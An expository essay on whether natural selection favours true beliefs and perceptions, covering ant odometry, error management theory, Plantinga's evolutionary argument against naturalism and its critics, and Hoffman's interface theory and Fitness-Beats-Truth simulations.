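They trained ants to walk along a straight metal channel from the nest to a feeder 10 metres away. Then they caught ants at the feeder, changed the length of their legs, gave them a piece of food and put them in a parallel channel to run home. An ant in this position runs steadily until it reaches the place where the nest ought to be, then turns round and paces back and forth in search of the entrance. The researchers took the centre of this search as the ant's estimate of the distance. They lengthened the legs of 25 ants by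 gluing on pig bristles as stilts, and shortened those of another 25 to stumps by cutting through the shin. Later, after these ants had gone back into the nest and come out to the feeder again on their altered legs, the researchers repeated the test. The median distances were as follows:

| Legs | Changed at the feeder | Already changed on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
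| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants with normal legs searched at 10.20 metres. An ant that walks out on normal legs and home on stilts takes about the right number of steps, but the longer steps carry it past the nest. If it makes both journeys on stilts, it is accurate again. So the ant doesn't need to know how long its steps are in metres, provided a step home is as long as a step out.

A simple step count does not fit the results perfectly. High-speed films of other ants showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14 per cent, from 13.0 to 14.8 millimetres. That alone would take an ant about 11.6 metres, not the 15.3 observed. The researchers got a much closer prediction, 14.25 metres, by assuming that ants on stilts ran at 0.48 metres per second, although they had measured 0.29. Stumps shortened the stride by a third, and the prediction for ants on stumps agreed reasonably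 well without a speed correction. A follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a mechanism that takes account of stride length and walking speed as well as the number of steps. Presumably the ant judges its stride from the usual relation between leg movement and distance, which stilts would change.

The ant's sense of distance is reliable in its normal environment, where legs don't change length mid-journey. Its internal state tracks leg movements, which nearly always correlate with distance, as day length does with the season for the migrating bird. An ant on stilts can't detect its mistake until it stops running and the nest isn't there.

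We should expect selection to have made the ant so accurate, because every trip tests its estimate. An ant that stops five metres short is about as lost as one that runs five metres too far. When errors in either direction do about the same harm, and bigger errors do more, the estimates that are best for survival are also closest to the truth.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Often the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Someone who flees from a fire that isn't there loses some sleep, whereas someone who stays in bed during a real one may die. Let p be the probability of a fire given the evidence, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Assume that being right costs nothing. Sounding the alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is worth sounding when

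pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If F is 10 and M is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. Even when the alarm is working as it should, about 99 in 100 alarms set off by evidence that just reaches this threshold will be false.

Suppose that on each of 1,000 nights a householder smells smoke, and the probability of fire is 2 per cent. A householder who gets up every time makes 980 mistakes, which do 9,800 units of harm in total. One who always stays in bed makes only 20 mistakes, but they do 20,000 units of harm. If the harm is in lost offspring, selection will favour the householder who always gets up, despite being wrong 49 times as often. A creature can therefore be wrong nearly all the time about one kind of danger and do very well, even though Quine was right that creatures which are always wrong tend to die out.

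The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle applied this reasoning to people in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). Their error management theory predicts that if one kind of mistake did more harm than another over our evolutionary history, human judgement will lean towards the less harmful one. Sometimes that means fearing too much and sometimes hoping too much, hence the title. If an attempt risks little and success would bring a great deal, a hopeful person will fail often and still gain overall.

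Vlerick and Broadbent report a reply from Wilkins and his colleague Paul Griffiths, who deny that such biases put fitness in conflict with truth. With fixed evidence and resources, no animal can reduce its misses without increasing its false alarms, so selection has to balance the two. Brains also need a lot of energy, and ours uses up to 20 per cent of the oxygen we consume. A rule that needs little energy but is sometimes wrong may therefore produce more true beliefs overall than a more demanding rule that is always right. On this view, biases maximise true belief within the limits an animal faces.

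That is plausible for rules of thumb that need little computation, but it can't be right about the alarm. A threshold of one half produces the fewest mistakes, because the alarm then sounds only when a fire is more likely than not. Lowering the threshold to 1 per cent adds mistakes to reduce harm. If each alarm is a belief that there is a fire, selection has favoured more false beliefs over fewer, even though the evidence and the brain are the same in both cases.

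### Does the bias reach belief?

The philosopher Stephen Stich used cases like this in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) to argue that we can't assume evolution has given us reliable ways of forming beliefs. He reasoned that a cautious animal that infers danger from slight evidence will be wrong more often than one that waits for better evidence, yet selection may well favour the cautious one.

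But the householder who gets up may think that it is almost certainly toast, and go downstairs because checking is easy. People likewise buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The alarm rule doesn't require anyone to exaggerate the danger, and it works only if p is correct. Someone who puts the chance of fire at 0.1 per cent when it is really 2 per cent will sleep through fires, and someone who always puts it at 50 per cent will get up far too often. So even when one error does much more harm than the other, and this biases action heavily, selection can still favour well-calibrated beliefs, which are held with a confidence that matches how often they are right.

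Accurate belief also helps when the stakes change. Suppose a rustle in the grass means a leopard one time in 50. A forager with little to lose by running, for whom F is 10 and M is 1,000, should run. The next day she hears the same rustle beside the only water for miles, and running would mean leaving without a drink, which raises F to 2,000. The threshold is now 2,000/3,000, or about 67 per cent, so she should stay. If she believes the chance of a leopard is 2 per cent, she can choose well on both days. If selection had made her certain that every rustle is a leopard, she would run both times and might die of thirst.

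In *When Is It Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* (2001), the philosopher Christopher Stephens modelled how beliefs and desires together affect fitness. He argued that natural selection favours reliable inference in a broad range of circumstances, though not in all of them. The range may be broad partly because, as with the forager, a belief usually affects many decisions, and an exaggeration that helps with one will often do harm in another.

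Still, some biases seem to affect more than action. Haselton and Nettle give the example that people hear an approaching sound as closer than a receding one at the same distance. Listeners in a laboratory aren't running away from anything, so this bias must lie in what they perceive. It needn't extend to what they believe, because a listener who knows about the effect can allow for it, just as people know that a straight stick only looks bent in water. But our ancestors didn't know about the effect, and probably believed the sound was as close as it seemed.

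### When a false belief can win

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett count a false belief as an adaptive misbelief only if it was systematically useful in the evolutionary past, and useful in itself. It must also be a real belief, not just a cautious way of acting. Of the candidates they surveyed, they thought only positive illusions qualified, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects. Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues explain in *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2017) that such illusions might improve people's performance. These illusions closely resemble the "pleasing and encouraging visions" that Peirce thought selection might favour.

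Nieminen and colleagues add that adaptive misbeliefs are rare, if they exist at all, and that every proposed kind is disputed. McKay and Dennett themselves think that natural selection rewards beliefs only for aiding survival, but that true beliefs are likely to do so in most circumstances.

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modeled the case for overconfidence mathematically in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each knows its own strength but sees the other's with some error, and claims the resource if it believes itself the stronger. An overconfident individual adds a fixed amount to its own strength before comparing. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads as long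 as r is large enough relative to c, and that unbiased individuals persist only under limited conditions. The result depends on the error in judging rivals, because overconfidence helps individuals by leading them to claim resources when they can't be sure who is stronger.

Overconfidence helps in this model because it makes up for an overcautious rule. An unbiased individual claims the resource only if it thinks it is the stronger. Yet against a rival who is sure to fight, a claim is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning exceeds c/r. If the resource is worth 10 (r) and fighting does 2 units of harm (c), the threshold is only 20 per cent, so the unbiased individual passes up many fights that would be worth the risk.

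A bolder decision rule would work just as well as overconfidence. Let a be an individual's own strength and b its estimate of the rival's strength. An individual that overestimates its own strength by k makes a claim when a + k > b. This is equivalent to a > b − k, the rule for an individual that judges its own strength accurately but makes a claim unless the rival looks stronger by k or more. The two behave identically in every contest, so even if the model shows that selection favours bold behaviour, it can't show that selection favours a false belief over an accurate one combined with a bold policy.

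The false belief can do better only if something prevents the accurate creature from adopting the right policy. An animal may be unable to adjust its policy, or may not have time to weigh probabilities and stakes. A single inner state that means "danger" and triggers flight may then be the best it can do, at least if the stakes are much the same each time. In people, a belief may also have effects that a policy can't easily copy. Someone who sincerely expects to win may train harder, or may frighten off a rival who would have seen through a bluff. But rivals will stop backing down if they learn that confident people are often weak.

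## Plantinga's argument that evolution undermines trust in our beliefs

Cases like the smoke alarm suggest at most that selection favours some false beliefs about some dangers. Plantinga draws a much broader conclusion from the fact that selection acts on behaviour. He argues that anyone who believes our minds evolved without guidance from God has a reason to distrust all of their beliefs, including that one. Philosophers call this the evolutionary argument against naturalism.

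Plantinga defines naturalism as the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. This is stronger than atheism, because a follower of Hegel might reject God but believe in the Absolute, which Plantinga thinks is too much like God for a naturalist to accept. He also assumes that naturalists are materialists about human beings, as nearly all of them are, so for them a belief must be some kind of structure in the nervous system. He argues against the combination of evolution and naturalism, and has no objection to evolution itself, since God could have guided it.

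### The argument in outline

Let R be the claim that our cognitive faculties are reliable, N naturalism, and E the claim that we evolved in the way current biology describes. P(R | N & E) is then the probability that our faculties are reliable if N and E are both true. Hendricks and Anderson (2020), in *Does the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism Defeat God’s Beliefs?*, give Plantinga's 2011 version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

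1. P(R | N & E) is low.
2. People who accept N and E and realise this therefore have a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R also defeats all of a person's other beliefs, among them N and E.
4. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept N and E together.

Naturalism could still be true even if the argument succeeds, because the conclusion is only about what a person can rationally believe. Plantinga also thinks the argument works if the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, is "inscrutable", meaning that we can't estimate it at all.

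### Paul and the tiger

To keep our confidence in our own minds out of the matter, Plantinga imagines creatures much like us on a planet much like Earth. Whether their faculties are likely to be reliable depends, he says, on how their beliefs relate to their behaviour. He considers four possibilities:

- Beliefs don't cause behaviour. This is epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley, who defended it, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine.
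- Beliefs cause behaviour, but not because of what they are about. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, report Plantinga's comparison with a ball that breaks a window. The ball may be a birthday present, but that isn't why the glass breaks.
- The content of beliefs does affect behaviour, but in ways that harm the creature.
- The content of beliefs affects behaviour in ways that help the creature to survive and reproduce.

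If the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones, so Plantinga thinks reliable faculties would be unlikely. He considers the possibility that beliefs affect behaviour in harmful ways too improbable to matter. The last possibility is the common-sense view that the content of our beliefs affects our behaviour in ways that help us survive, in which case one might expect our faculties to be reliable.

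Plantinga replies with a story about Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a hungry tiger. Paul needs to run, and he will if he wants to live and believes the tiger is dangerous. But he will also run if he wants to pet the tiger and believes that running away is the best way to do it, or if he wants to win a race and mistakes the tiger for the starting signal. An odd desire can make up for a false belief, so Paul's survival is poor evidence that he believed anything true.

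One false belief might save Paul once, but the argument needs creatures whose beliefs are mostly false. Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, imagines a tribe who think that everything is a witch or a demon. They believe that a certain witch is good to eat, or that a certain demon is likely to eat them. They eat and flee at the right times, but all these beliefs are false if there are no witches or demons.

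Plantinga then offers some rough figures. He puts the chance that content affects behaviour, given N and E, at 0.3. If it does, he allows a 0.9 chance of reliable faculties, and if it doesn't, 0.2. Then:

P(R | N & E) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Plantinga calls the idea of a calculation here "laughable", and says that other reasonable figures would not significantly change the result. But he mentions one alternative, that the content of beliefs is as likely as not to affect behaviour, which gives a probability of 0.55 that our faculties are reliable. They would then be more likely to be reliable than not. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that content probably does not affect behaviour.

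### A thousand independent beliefs

Elsewhere in the same essay, Plantinga reaches a much smaller number. Suppose that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is useful, so each belief has a 1/2 chance of being true. Suppose also that a reliable mind needs at least three-quarters of its beliefs to be true. With ten beliefs, that means at least eight. Ten beliefs can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Exactly eight are true in 45 of these, nine in 10, and all ten in 1, so the chance of a reliable mind is 56/1,024, or about 5.5 per cent. For 1,000 beliefs, Plantinga puts the chance at less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

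The number gets so small because he assumes that the beliefs are independent, like coin tosses. Suppose instead that half the thermometers from a factory are good and give the right temperature 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are bad and do so 10 per cent of the time. If you buy one at random, the chance that any given reading is right is still 1/2. But a good thermometer has a 93 per cent chance of giving at least eight right readings in ten, and a bad one has almost none, so your overall chance is about 46 per cent. Your chance of getting at least 750 right readings in 1,000 is almost exactly 50 per cent.

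Beliefs from one faculty tend to be right or wrong together, like readings from one thermometer. Someone whose eyes judge distance well today will probably judge it well tomorrow, and a colour-blind person makes the same mistakes repeatedly. Plantinga stipulates that beliefs are independent of one another but gives no reason to expect this. Dropping the assumption doesn't show that evolved faculties are reliable, since evolution might produce mostly unreliable ones. Counting beliefs can't establish that, so it would take an argument about how evolution produces faculties.

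The probability of 1/2 is doubtful too. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, says it comes from the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give two possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour either. He imagines a historian who knows nothing about a mathematician and so gives each of the mathematician's ten theorems a 1/2 chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is then about 0.1 per cent, so the historian concludes that the mathematician is incompetent without having read any of the proofs.

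Marques Segundo also argues that giving a belief a 1/2 chance of being true begs the question, because it assumes that the faculty that produced the belief is useless. Suppose a predator is nearby half the time, and a creature believes one is nearby on 95 per cent of those occasions and on 5 per cent of the others. When the creature has this belief, it is right 95 per cent of the time. That figure would fall to 50 per cent only if the creature formed the belief equally often whether or not a predator was there.

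In a passage that Hendricks and Anderson quote, Plantinga denies that philosophers have really discredited the principle of indifference, and says that "we project properties all the time" and do so sensibly. But projecting a property means expecting new cases to resemble known ones, and nobody has examined a sample of unguided minds and found half of their beliefs true. Ignorance doesn't lead to his tiny number either. If we know nothing about a faculty, we might treat every degree of reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Each belief would still have a 1/2 chance of being true, but the chance that at least 750 in 1,000 are true would be about 25 per cent.

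Plantinga has a better defence against the charge of begging the question. As well as appealing to ignorance, he argues that selection can't favour true content over false. If he is right, an evolved belief might well be no better than a guess.

### Whether content can come apart from behaviour

In *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted* (2012), the British philosopher Stephen Law rejects this claim about selection. As Boudry and Vlerick explain, he thinks that what a belief is about is conceptually linked to what it leads people to do. Suppose that an inner state, together with a strong desire for water, usually makes people walk five miles south. Then it is quite likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south, and very unlikely to be the belief that there is water five miles north, even if the content has no causal power of its own. If people with this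 state survive because there really is water to the south, selection has favoured a true belief.

Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of treating content as a label that one could stick on any brain state. If someone swaps the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys, the keys still do what they did before. The key that enters a 3 still means 3 because of how it is connected to the rest of the device, and its new label is wrong.

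Plantinga's reply to a closely related objection would apply here. He considers the view that having a certain content just is having certain neural properties. He says those properties move the muscles in the same way whether the content is true or false, so truth is irrelevant to whether the belief is adaptive. He also points out that a theory of what a belief is about doesn't make the belief true. *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (Lemos, 2003) quotes him asking why he couldn't have a false belief about a tree, such as that a beech is an elm.

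Plantinga is right that a belief's content is different from its truth. But the same movements can have different results in different places. Two thirsty people who believe there is water to the south will walk the same way, but only the one whose belief is true will get a drink. Selection acts on the results of behaviour, which depend on the world as well as on how the body moves.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga’s Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, illustrate the logical point with a barometer. If you know that a storm is coming, a low reading is no further evidence about whether it will rain, but that doesn't mean low readings are no guide to rain. Similarly, if we know that a set of beliefs produces adaptive behaviour, whether the beliefs are true may make no further difference to whether they spread. True beliefs may still be much more likely than false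 ones to produce adaptive behaviour.

### False beliefs in new situations

Paul's false belief that running away is the way to pet a tiger keeps him safe from tigers. But if he thinks that running away is the way to get hold of any animal, he will also run away from the deer he wants for dinner. In an earlier draft, *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, Law develops this point by distinguishing a false belief from an unreliable faculty. Evolution might match one false belief with a desire that makes it harmless, but an unreliable faculty keeps producing new beliefs.

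Law imagines a hominid who expects the opposite of whatever he has observed. He sees that those who eat live and those who don't eat die, and concludes that eating will kill him. If he also wants to die, he will eat and so survive. Then he sees that those who hunt and forage get food, and concludes that hunting and foraging will leave him without any. He still wants food because he thinks eating it will kill him, so he stays at home and starves. Law argues that no fixed set of desires could make every conclusion of such reasoning harmless.

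Lemos reports a similar objection by the philosopher Evan Fales, along with Plantinga's reply. In it, Plantinga describes people who think God created everything and can refer to things only as creatures, as in "the tiger creature approaching me is dangerous". If there is no God, all their beliefs are false, but they can still reason from one belief to the next and act appropriately.

This answers the objection about new situations, but only because these people are right about nearly everything that matters to them. Their encoding separates tigers from trees and danger from safety, and the mistake about God makes no difference to any prediction. The example therefore doesn't describe a mind whose beliefs nobody should trust. Plantinga replies that one could invent schemes in which the beliefs are not even loosely accurate. For example, instead of believing that an apple is red, the tribe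 might believe that it contains a particular witch, which they find in all and only red things. But if their word for that witch works exactly as our word "red" does, we have little reason to translate it as the name of a witch. Boudry and Vlerick's point about the calculator keys applies here too.

Selection may also never have had such schemes to choose from. Fitelson and Sober observe that shooting lions with machine guns would be very useful to zebras, but zebras don't do it because no zebra ever had a machine gun. Selection acts on the variants that exist, so a philosopher who can imagine adaptive beliefs about witches hasn't shown that any ancestor held them. Lemos adds that the earliest human beliefs were probably more like "that's food" or "that's dangerous", which don't involve gods or witches.

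Plantinga also notes that many organisms do well without beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick reply that this doesn't show what happens to an animal that has come to depend on them, just as the survival of bacteria without wings doesn't show that a swallow could survive without them.

### From low probability to a defeater

Even if P(R | N & E) is low, Plantinga still has to show that this gives the naturalist a reason to doubt R. He argues from two analogies. In the first, you learn that your thermometer came from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some unreliable instruments. You can't say how likely yours is to work, and if it is your only source of information, you shouldn't believe what it reads. In the second, you land on a distant planet and find something like a radio that produces English sentences about matters you know nothing about, such as whether Caesar had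 eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. You don't know what made it or why, so you shouldn't trust it.

These examples are convincing because you have nothing else to go on. Fitelson and Sober object that a belief can be improbable given one piece of information but probable given everything you know. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a standard pack is 1 in 52, but if you draw it, you still believe that you did, and you don't conclude that someone has tampered with the pack. Naturalists may likewise have reasons to believe R that don't come from N and E. An inscrutable probability doesn't generally defeat a belief either. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but this is no reason to doubt it.

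Plantinga accepts that improbability alone isn't enough. He suggests restricting the principle to beliefs about the origin of our cognitive faculties, which rules out examples like birds and relativity. He also limits which beliefs a naturalist may use to prevent the doubt. According to Hendricks and Anderson, she can't appeal to R, anything equivalent to R, or any belief that entails R when combined with N or E. Otherwise, he says, no belief could be defeated.

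These limits are reasonable, but they still let the naturalist appeal to much of what she believes about our origins. She believes, for instance, that ancestors who misjudged distances fell out of trees more often. This makes good judgement of distance more likely without entailing that our faculties are reliable in general. Plantinga would object that her defence is epistemically circular, meaning that it relies on the faculties it is supposed to support, because she used them to learn this fact. But she learned about evolution in the same way, and he uses her belief in evolution to raise the doubt. He may use an opponent's beliefs to show that they undermine each other, but if he uses some of her beliefs about our origins, he should use the rest as well.

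The third premise also has a gap. R is the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. Fitelson and Sober point out that someone could stop believing that 90 per cent of their beliefs are true and still believe that at least half are. Losing confidence in R is therefore not enough to undermine every belief.

Fitelson and Sober had more success against Plantinga's separate 1993 argument that N and E are probably false. He took R to be nearly certain, treated naturalism and traditional theism as the only serious alternatives, and gave them comparable probabilities. But if each has a probability of about 1/2, and R has a probability of, say, 0.2 given naturalism and 1 given theism, then the overall probability of R is about 0.6, which isn't nearly certain. Plantinga has acknowledged that he confused the probability of R in itself with its probability given our background knowledge. He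 says he has since repaired that argument and that his main one is unaffected.

### Whether theism does any better

Plantinga thinks theists have no such problem, because they believe God made us in his image and so gave us the ability to know things. Fitelson and Sober reply that theists can't answer a general doubt about their own minds either. If someone challenges all our observations and rules of inference at once, the belief that an honest God designed us is open to challenge too.

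Plantinga could accept this and still claim an advantage for theism, because he argues that accepting naturalism creates a doubt about our faculties and accepting theism doesn't. Whether theism avoids that doubt depends on the details. People judge distances well but make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and Fitelson and Sober doubt that theism predicts this pattern as well as evolution does. A theist can say that God had reasons for allowing these mistakes, but then God might also have had reasons for allowing other mistakes.

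Plantinga thinks that God exists necessarily if at all. The philosopher Tyler Wunder pointed out in 2015 that, on this view, if theism is true, naturalism has an objective probability of zero. A probability conditional on something with zero probability is undefined, so P(R | N & E) would be undefined rather than low. Wunder reports that Plantinga conceded the point and suggested using epistemic probability instead, which concerns how strongly evidence supports a claim. Hendricks proposed another repair in 2018, replacing naturalism with the claim that neither God nor anything like him did anything to ensure that his creatures' faculties are reliable. The revised argument also challenges deists, and theists who think God left evolution to run by itself.

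Hendricks and Anderson then apply similar reasoning to God's own mind. Nobody made sure that God's faculties were reliable, and God, being omniscient, knows this, so he would seem to have a defeater for all of his beliefs. God might reply that he is omniscient, but that premise entails that his faculties are reliable, and Plantinga doesn't let the naturalist use a premise like that. Hendricks and Anderson disagree about whether this problem can be solved.

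### The retreat to metaphysics

Plantinga first used the story of Paul to cast doubt on beliefs about tigers. According to Evolving Thoughts' *What, however, is the EAAN?* (2012), he later presented the argument as one about a metaphysical claim. He still argues in *Evolution versus Naturalism* that a creature's everyday beliefs could be mostly false. But he adds that if adaptive behaviour did make true beliefs likely, this would cover only beliefs connected with survival and reproduction, and not philosophy or highly abstract science. In a note to a 2007 essay, he allows that Darwin's own doubt may have applied to religious and philosophical beliefs, "such as naturalism", but not to beliefs such as that bread is nourishing and mud is not.

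A narrower argument is much more plausible. Being right about whether God exists gave our ancestors no obvious evolutionary advantage. If that makes our opinions on the subject untrustworthy, the naturalist has reason to doubt her naturalism, but she doesn't have a defeater for everything she believes. She can trust her eyes when she examines a fossil, and Fitelson and Sober note that a rule of inference that helps people avoid tigers may work just as well in quantum physics. She could then still believe in evolution on the evidence, but she would need separate support for her belief that nothing guided it.

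The narrower argument also supports theism less. Plantinga can say that God gave us a capacity to know about him, but the world's religions contradict each other about what he is like, so many people who use this capacity must get it wrong. Someone who accepted only the narrower doubt might reasonably become agnostic about God but still believe in ordinary things like tigers. Darwin's own position was close to this.

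## Simulated perceivers: does fitness reward seeing the world as it is?

The narrower form of Plantinga's argument does not question everyday perception, but the American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman does. He argues that natural selection has tuned our senses to whatever helps us survive and reproduce, and that it generally favors such senses over truthful ones. If he is right, even space, time and solid objects may be features of how our species perceives, not of the world itself. Plantinga relied on stories and rough probabilities, whereas Hoffman and his colleagues offer simulations of evolution and a theorem.

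### Icons on a desktop

Most vision scientists assume that selection has made perception largely accurate. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (2013), Hoffman, Singh and Mark reconstruct the reasoning behind this assumption as the "True-Vision Argument". Truer perceptions are fitter, other things being equal, so the genes for them spread. Hoffman and his co-authors object that a true perception may take too much time or energy to compute, or may describe things that make no difference to the animal. They also point to animals that rely on very crude triggers. Males of one species of jewel beetle recognise females by their bumpy, glossy, brown wing cases. This worked well until people started leaving beer bottles about, some of which look so similar that males will abandon real females to mate with the bottles.

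According to Hoffman's interface theory of perception, our senses work in much the same way, though they guide far more flexible behaviour. He compares them with a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself has no colour and isn't in the corner of the machine. The icon is useful partly because it hides the circuits and voltages. Lewandowsky (2015), in *#interfacetheory*, illustrates the theory with a world where red and green berries are nutritious and blue and yellow ones make you sick. Creatures there should evolve to see only two colours, which he names "gred" and "byellue".

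For Hoffman, a percept can leave things out and still be truthful, as long as its encoding preserves the structure of what it represents. Mathematicians call such an encoding a homomorphism. A thermometer marked only "cold", "mild" and "hot" preserves the order of temperatures, although it merges many of them. One marked "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" loses that order, because it puts frost and scorching heat together. A strict interface is an encoding that, like the second thermometer, fails to preserve structure.

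### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, compare two organisms that compete for territories. Both have the same senses, and both know how likely each state of the world is and what it pays. They differ only in how they choose between percepts:

- The "Truth" organism works out which single state of the world most probably caused each percept. It then picks the percept whose most probable cause pays best.
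- The "Fitness-only" organism averages the payoffs of all the states that might have caused each percept, weighted by their probabilities. It picks the percept with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two percepts:

| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance of causing percept 1 | Chance of causing percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
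| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

By Bayes' rule, percept 1 most probably comes from food B and percept 2 from food C. The Truth organism expects 4 from percept 1 and 3 from percept 2, so it chooses percept 1. But percept 2 has a 1/5 chance of coming from food A, which is worth 20, so its average worth is 1/5 × 20 + 1/5 × 4 + 3/5 × 3 = 6.6, while that of percept 1 is 5. The Fitness-only organism chooses percept 2 and does better.

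The core of the proof is simple. The Fitness-only organism picks whichever percept has the highest average payoff, so no other first choice can have a higher one. It can fail to dominate only if both organisms favour the same percept. In a draft of the paper, Prakash and colleagues put the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates at no less than

(n − 3) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of percepts, and the probability ranges over all possible payoffs and all prior probabilities of the world's states. With 5 percepts this is 1/2, and with 101 it is 98 per cent.

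A cautious reader might not put much weight on those figures, because the proof treats the two organisms' favourites as if they were paired at random. But the favourites will tend to agree, because the most probable cause of a percept also counts most in its average. If each percept had only one possible cause, the two organisms would always make the same choice, however many percepts there were.

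The label "Truth" is also misleading, because the Fitness-only strategy uses more of the truth by taking account of every possibility and how likely it is. Suppose a householder smells smoke that is probably from toast. Under the Truth strategy, she would act as if it were certainly toast and stay in bed, while under the Fitness-only strategy she would get up in case there is a fire. The theorem shows that acting on a best guess as though it were certain is a mistake. This result is compatible with having very accurate beliefs.

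Prakash and colleagues add that the theorem still holds when payoffs change over time, because both organisms face the same payoffs at any moment. But the Fitness-only organism can work out new averages only if it still knows how probable each state of the world is. If it had stored only that percept 2 is worth 6.6, it would keep choosing percept 2 after food A became poisonous.

### Eleven levels of water and two colours

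Both organisms in the theorem have the same encoding, so the theorem can't show which encodings selection favours. Hoffman's group had already studied that question with simulated competitions, in early work such as *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010). In a typical game, two players take turns to claim territories that hold different amounts of some resource. A player sees only one of a few colours for each territory, not the exact amount. The colours may stand for ranges of the amount or of the payoff.

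Hoffman and his co-authors report that truthful encodings often died out in these games when both using memory and computation reduced fitness and the payoff didn't simply rise or fall with the amount of a resource. They think the second condition is normal in nature. For example, too little salt kills a person, a modest amount is ideal, and too much kills.

In a later simulation, Hoffman and his co-authors let the encoding itself evolve. They adapted a program by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which a robot called Robby learns to collect soda cans on a grid of 100 squares. Robby perceives only the square he is on and the four next to it. They replaced the cans with water, in amounts from 0 to 10. These amounts were worth 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points, respectively. Robby saw each amount as either red or green. Eleven of his genes determined which amounts looked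 red, and another 243 determined what he did in each situation he could perceive. Fitter robots had more offspring, with some mutation.

After 500 generations the robots foraged well, and each had evolved one of two encodings. In one, the amounts 0, 1, 9 and 10 looked red and the rest green, and in the other the colours were reversed. With either encoding, the robots could tell whether an amount of water was good or bad for them, but not whether a bad amount was too little or too much. They had no use for that distinction because they could only drink the water.

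### A second use for the water

A smaller example shows what happens when a perceiver uses the same percept for two purposes. Suppose a pool is equally likely to be at any of four levels, worth 0, 5, 5 and 0 points in that order, and the perceiver has only two percepts. The perceiver sees two pools chosen at random and has to pick one.

If the perceiver's percepts separate low (levels 1 and 2) from high (levels 3 and 4), either percept means an average payoff of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so seeing the pools doesn't help it choose between them. If its percepts separate good (levels 2 and 3) from bad (levels 1 and 4), it gets 5 unless both pools are bad. That happens a quarter of the time, so its average payoff is 3/4 × 5 = 3.75. Selection for this task alone would favour the good-or-bad encoding.

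Suppose the perceiver must also keep its own pool near the middle by saying whether to add or remove water. Levels 1 and 2 need more water, and levels 3 and 4 need less.

| Encoding | Average payoff from choosing a pool | Right about adding or removing |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 2.5 | Always |
| Good or bad | 3.75 | Half the time |

A bad pool may be nearly dry or overflowing, so the second perceiver can only guess whether to add or remove water. If each correct answer about adding or removing earns v, the first perceiver gets 2.5 + v and the second gets 3.75 + v/2, so the first perceiver's low-or-high encoding is better overall when v is more than 2.5. A perceiver with four percepts could do both tasks as well as possible.

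The psychologist Barton Anderson made a similar objection to interface theory in 2015. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* (2026) quotes it at length. Animals have to keep conditions such as temperature and salt within limits by adjusting their behaviour from hour to hour. An animal that perceives only that something is wrong can't tell which way to correct it. Anderson concluded that one can accept the importance of fitness in evolution without accepting interface theory. His objection applies to any creature that can change its circumstances as well as choose among them, which includes nearly every animal.

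### Two thousand goals

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered whether serving more goals should make perception truthful. They saw "no principled reason why" it should, but called the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested it with simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*.

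Berke and colleagues kept the eleven amounts and the two colours. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random encodings. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, each from between 2 and 11 of the amounts. An agent always knew which payoff function applied to the current choice. It worked out whether red or green was worth more under that function and took something of the better colour. Fitter agents left more offspring, and each of the eleven colours in an offspring's encoding had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. Berke and colleagues tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, from 1 to 2,000, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. They left out payoff functions that only rise or only fall, since these would have made truthful encodings win trivially.

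An encoding counted as truthful if it preserved order, so that every amount seen as red was smaller than every amount seen as green, or the reverse. With one payoff function, the most common encoding at the end was truthful in only 8 per cent of simulations, which agrees with Hoffman's results. Some of these encodings were truthful only because the best amounts happened to lie at one end of the range. The share of simulations with a truthful encoding rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of all the surviving agents divided the amounts almost evenly, into groups of five and six.

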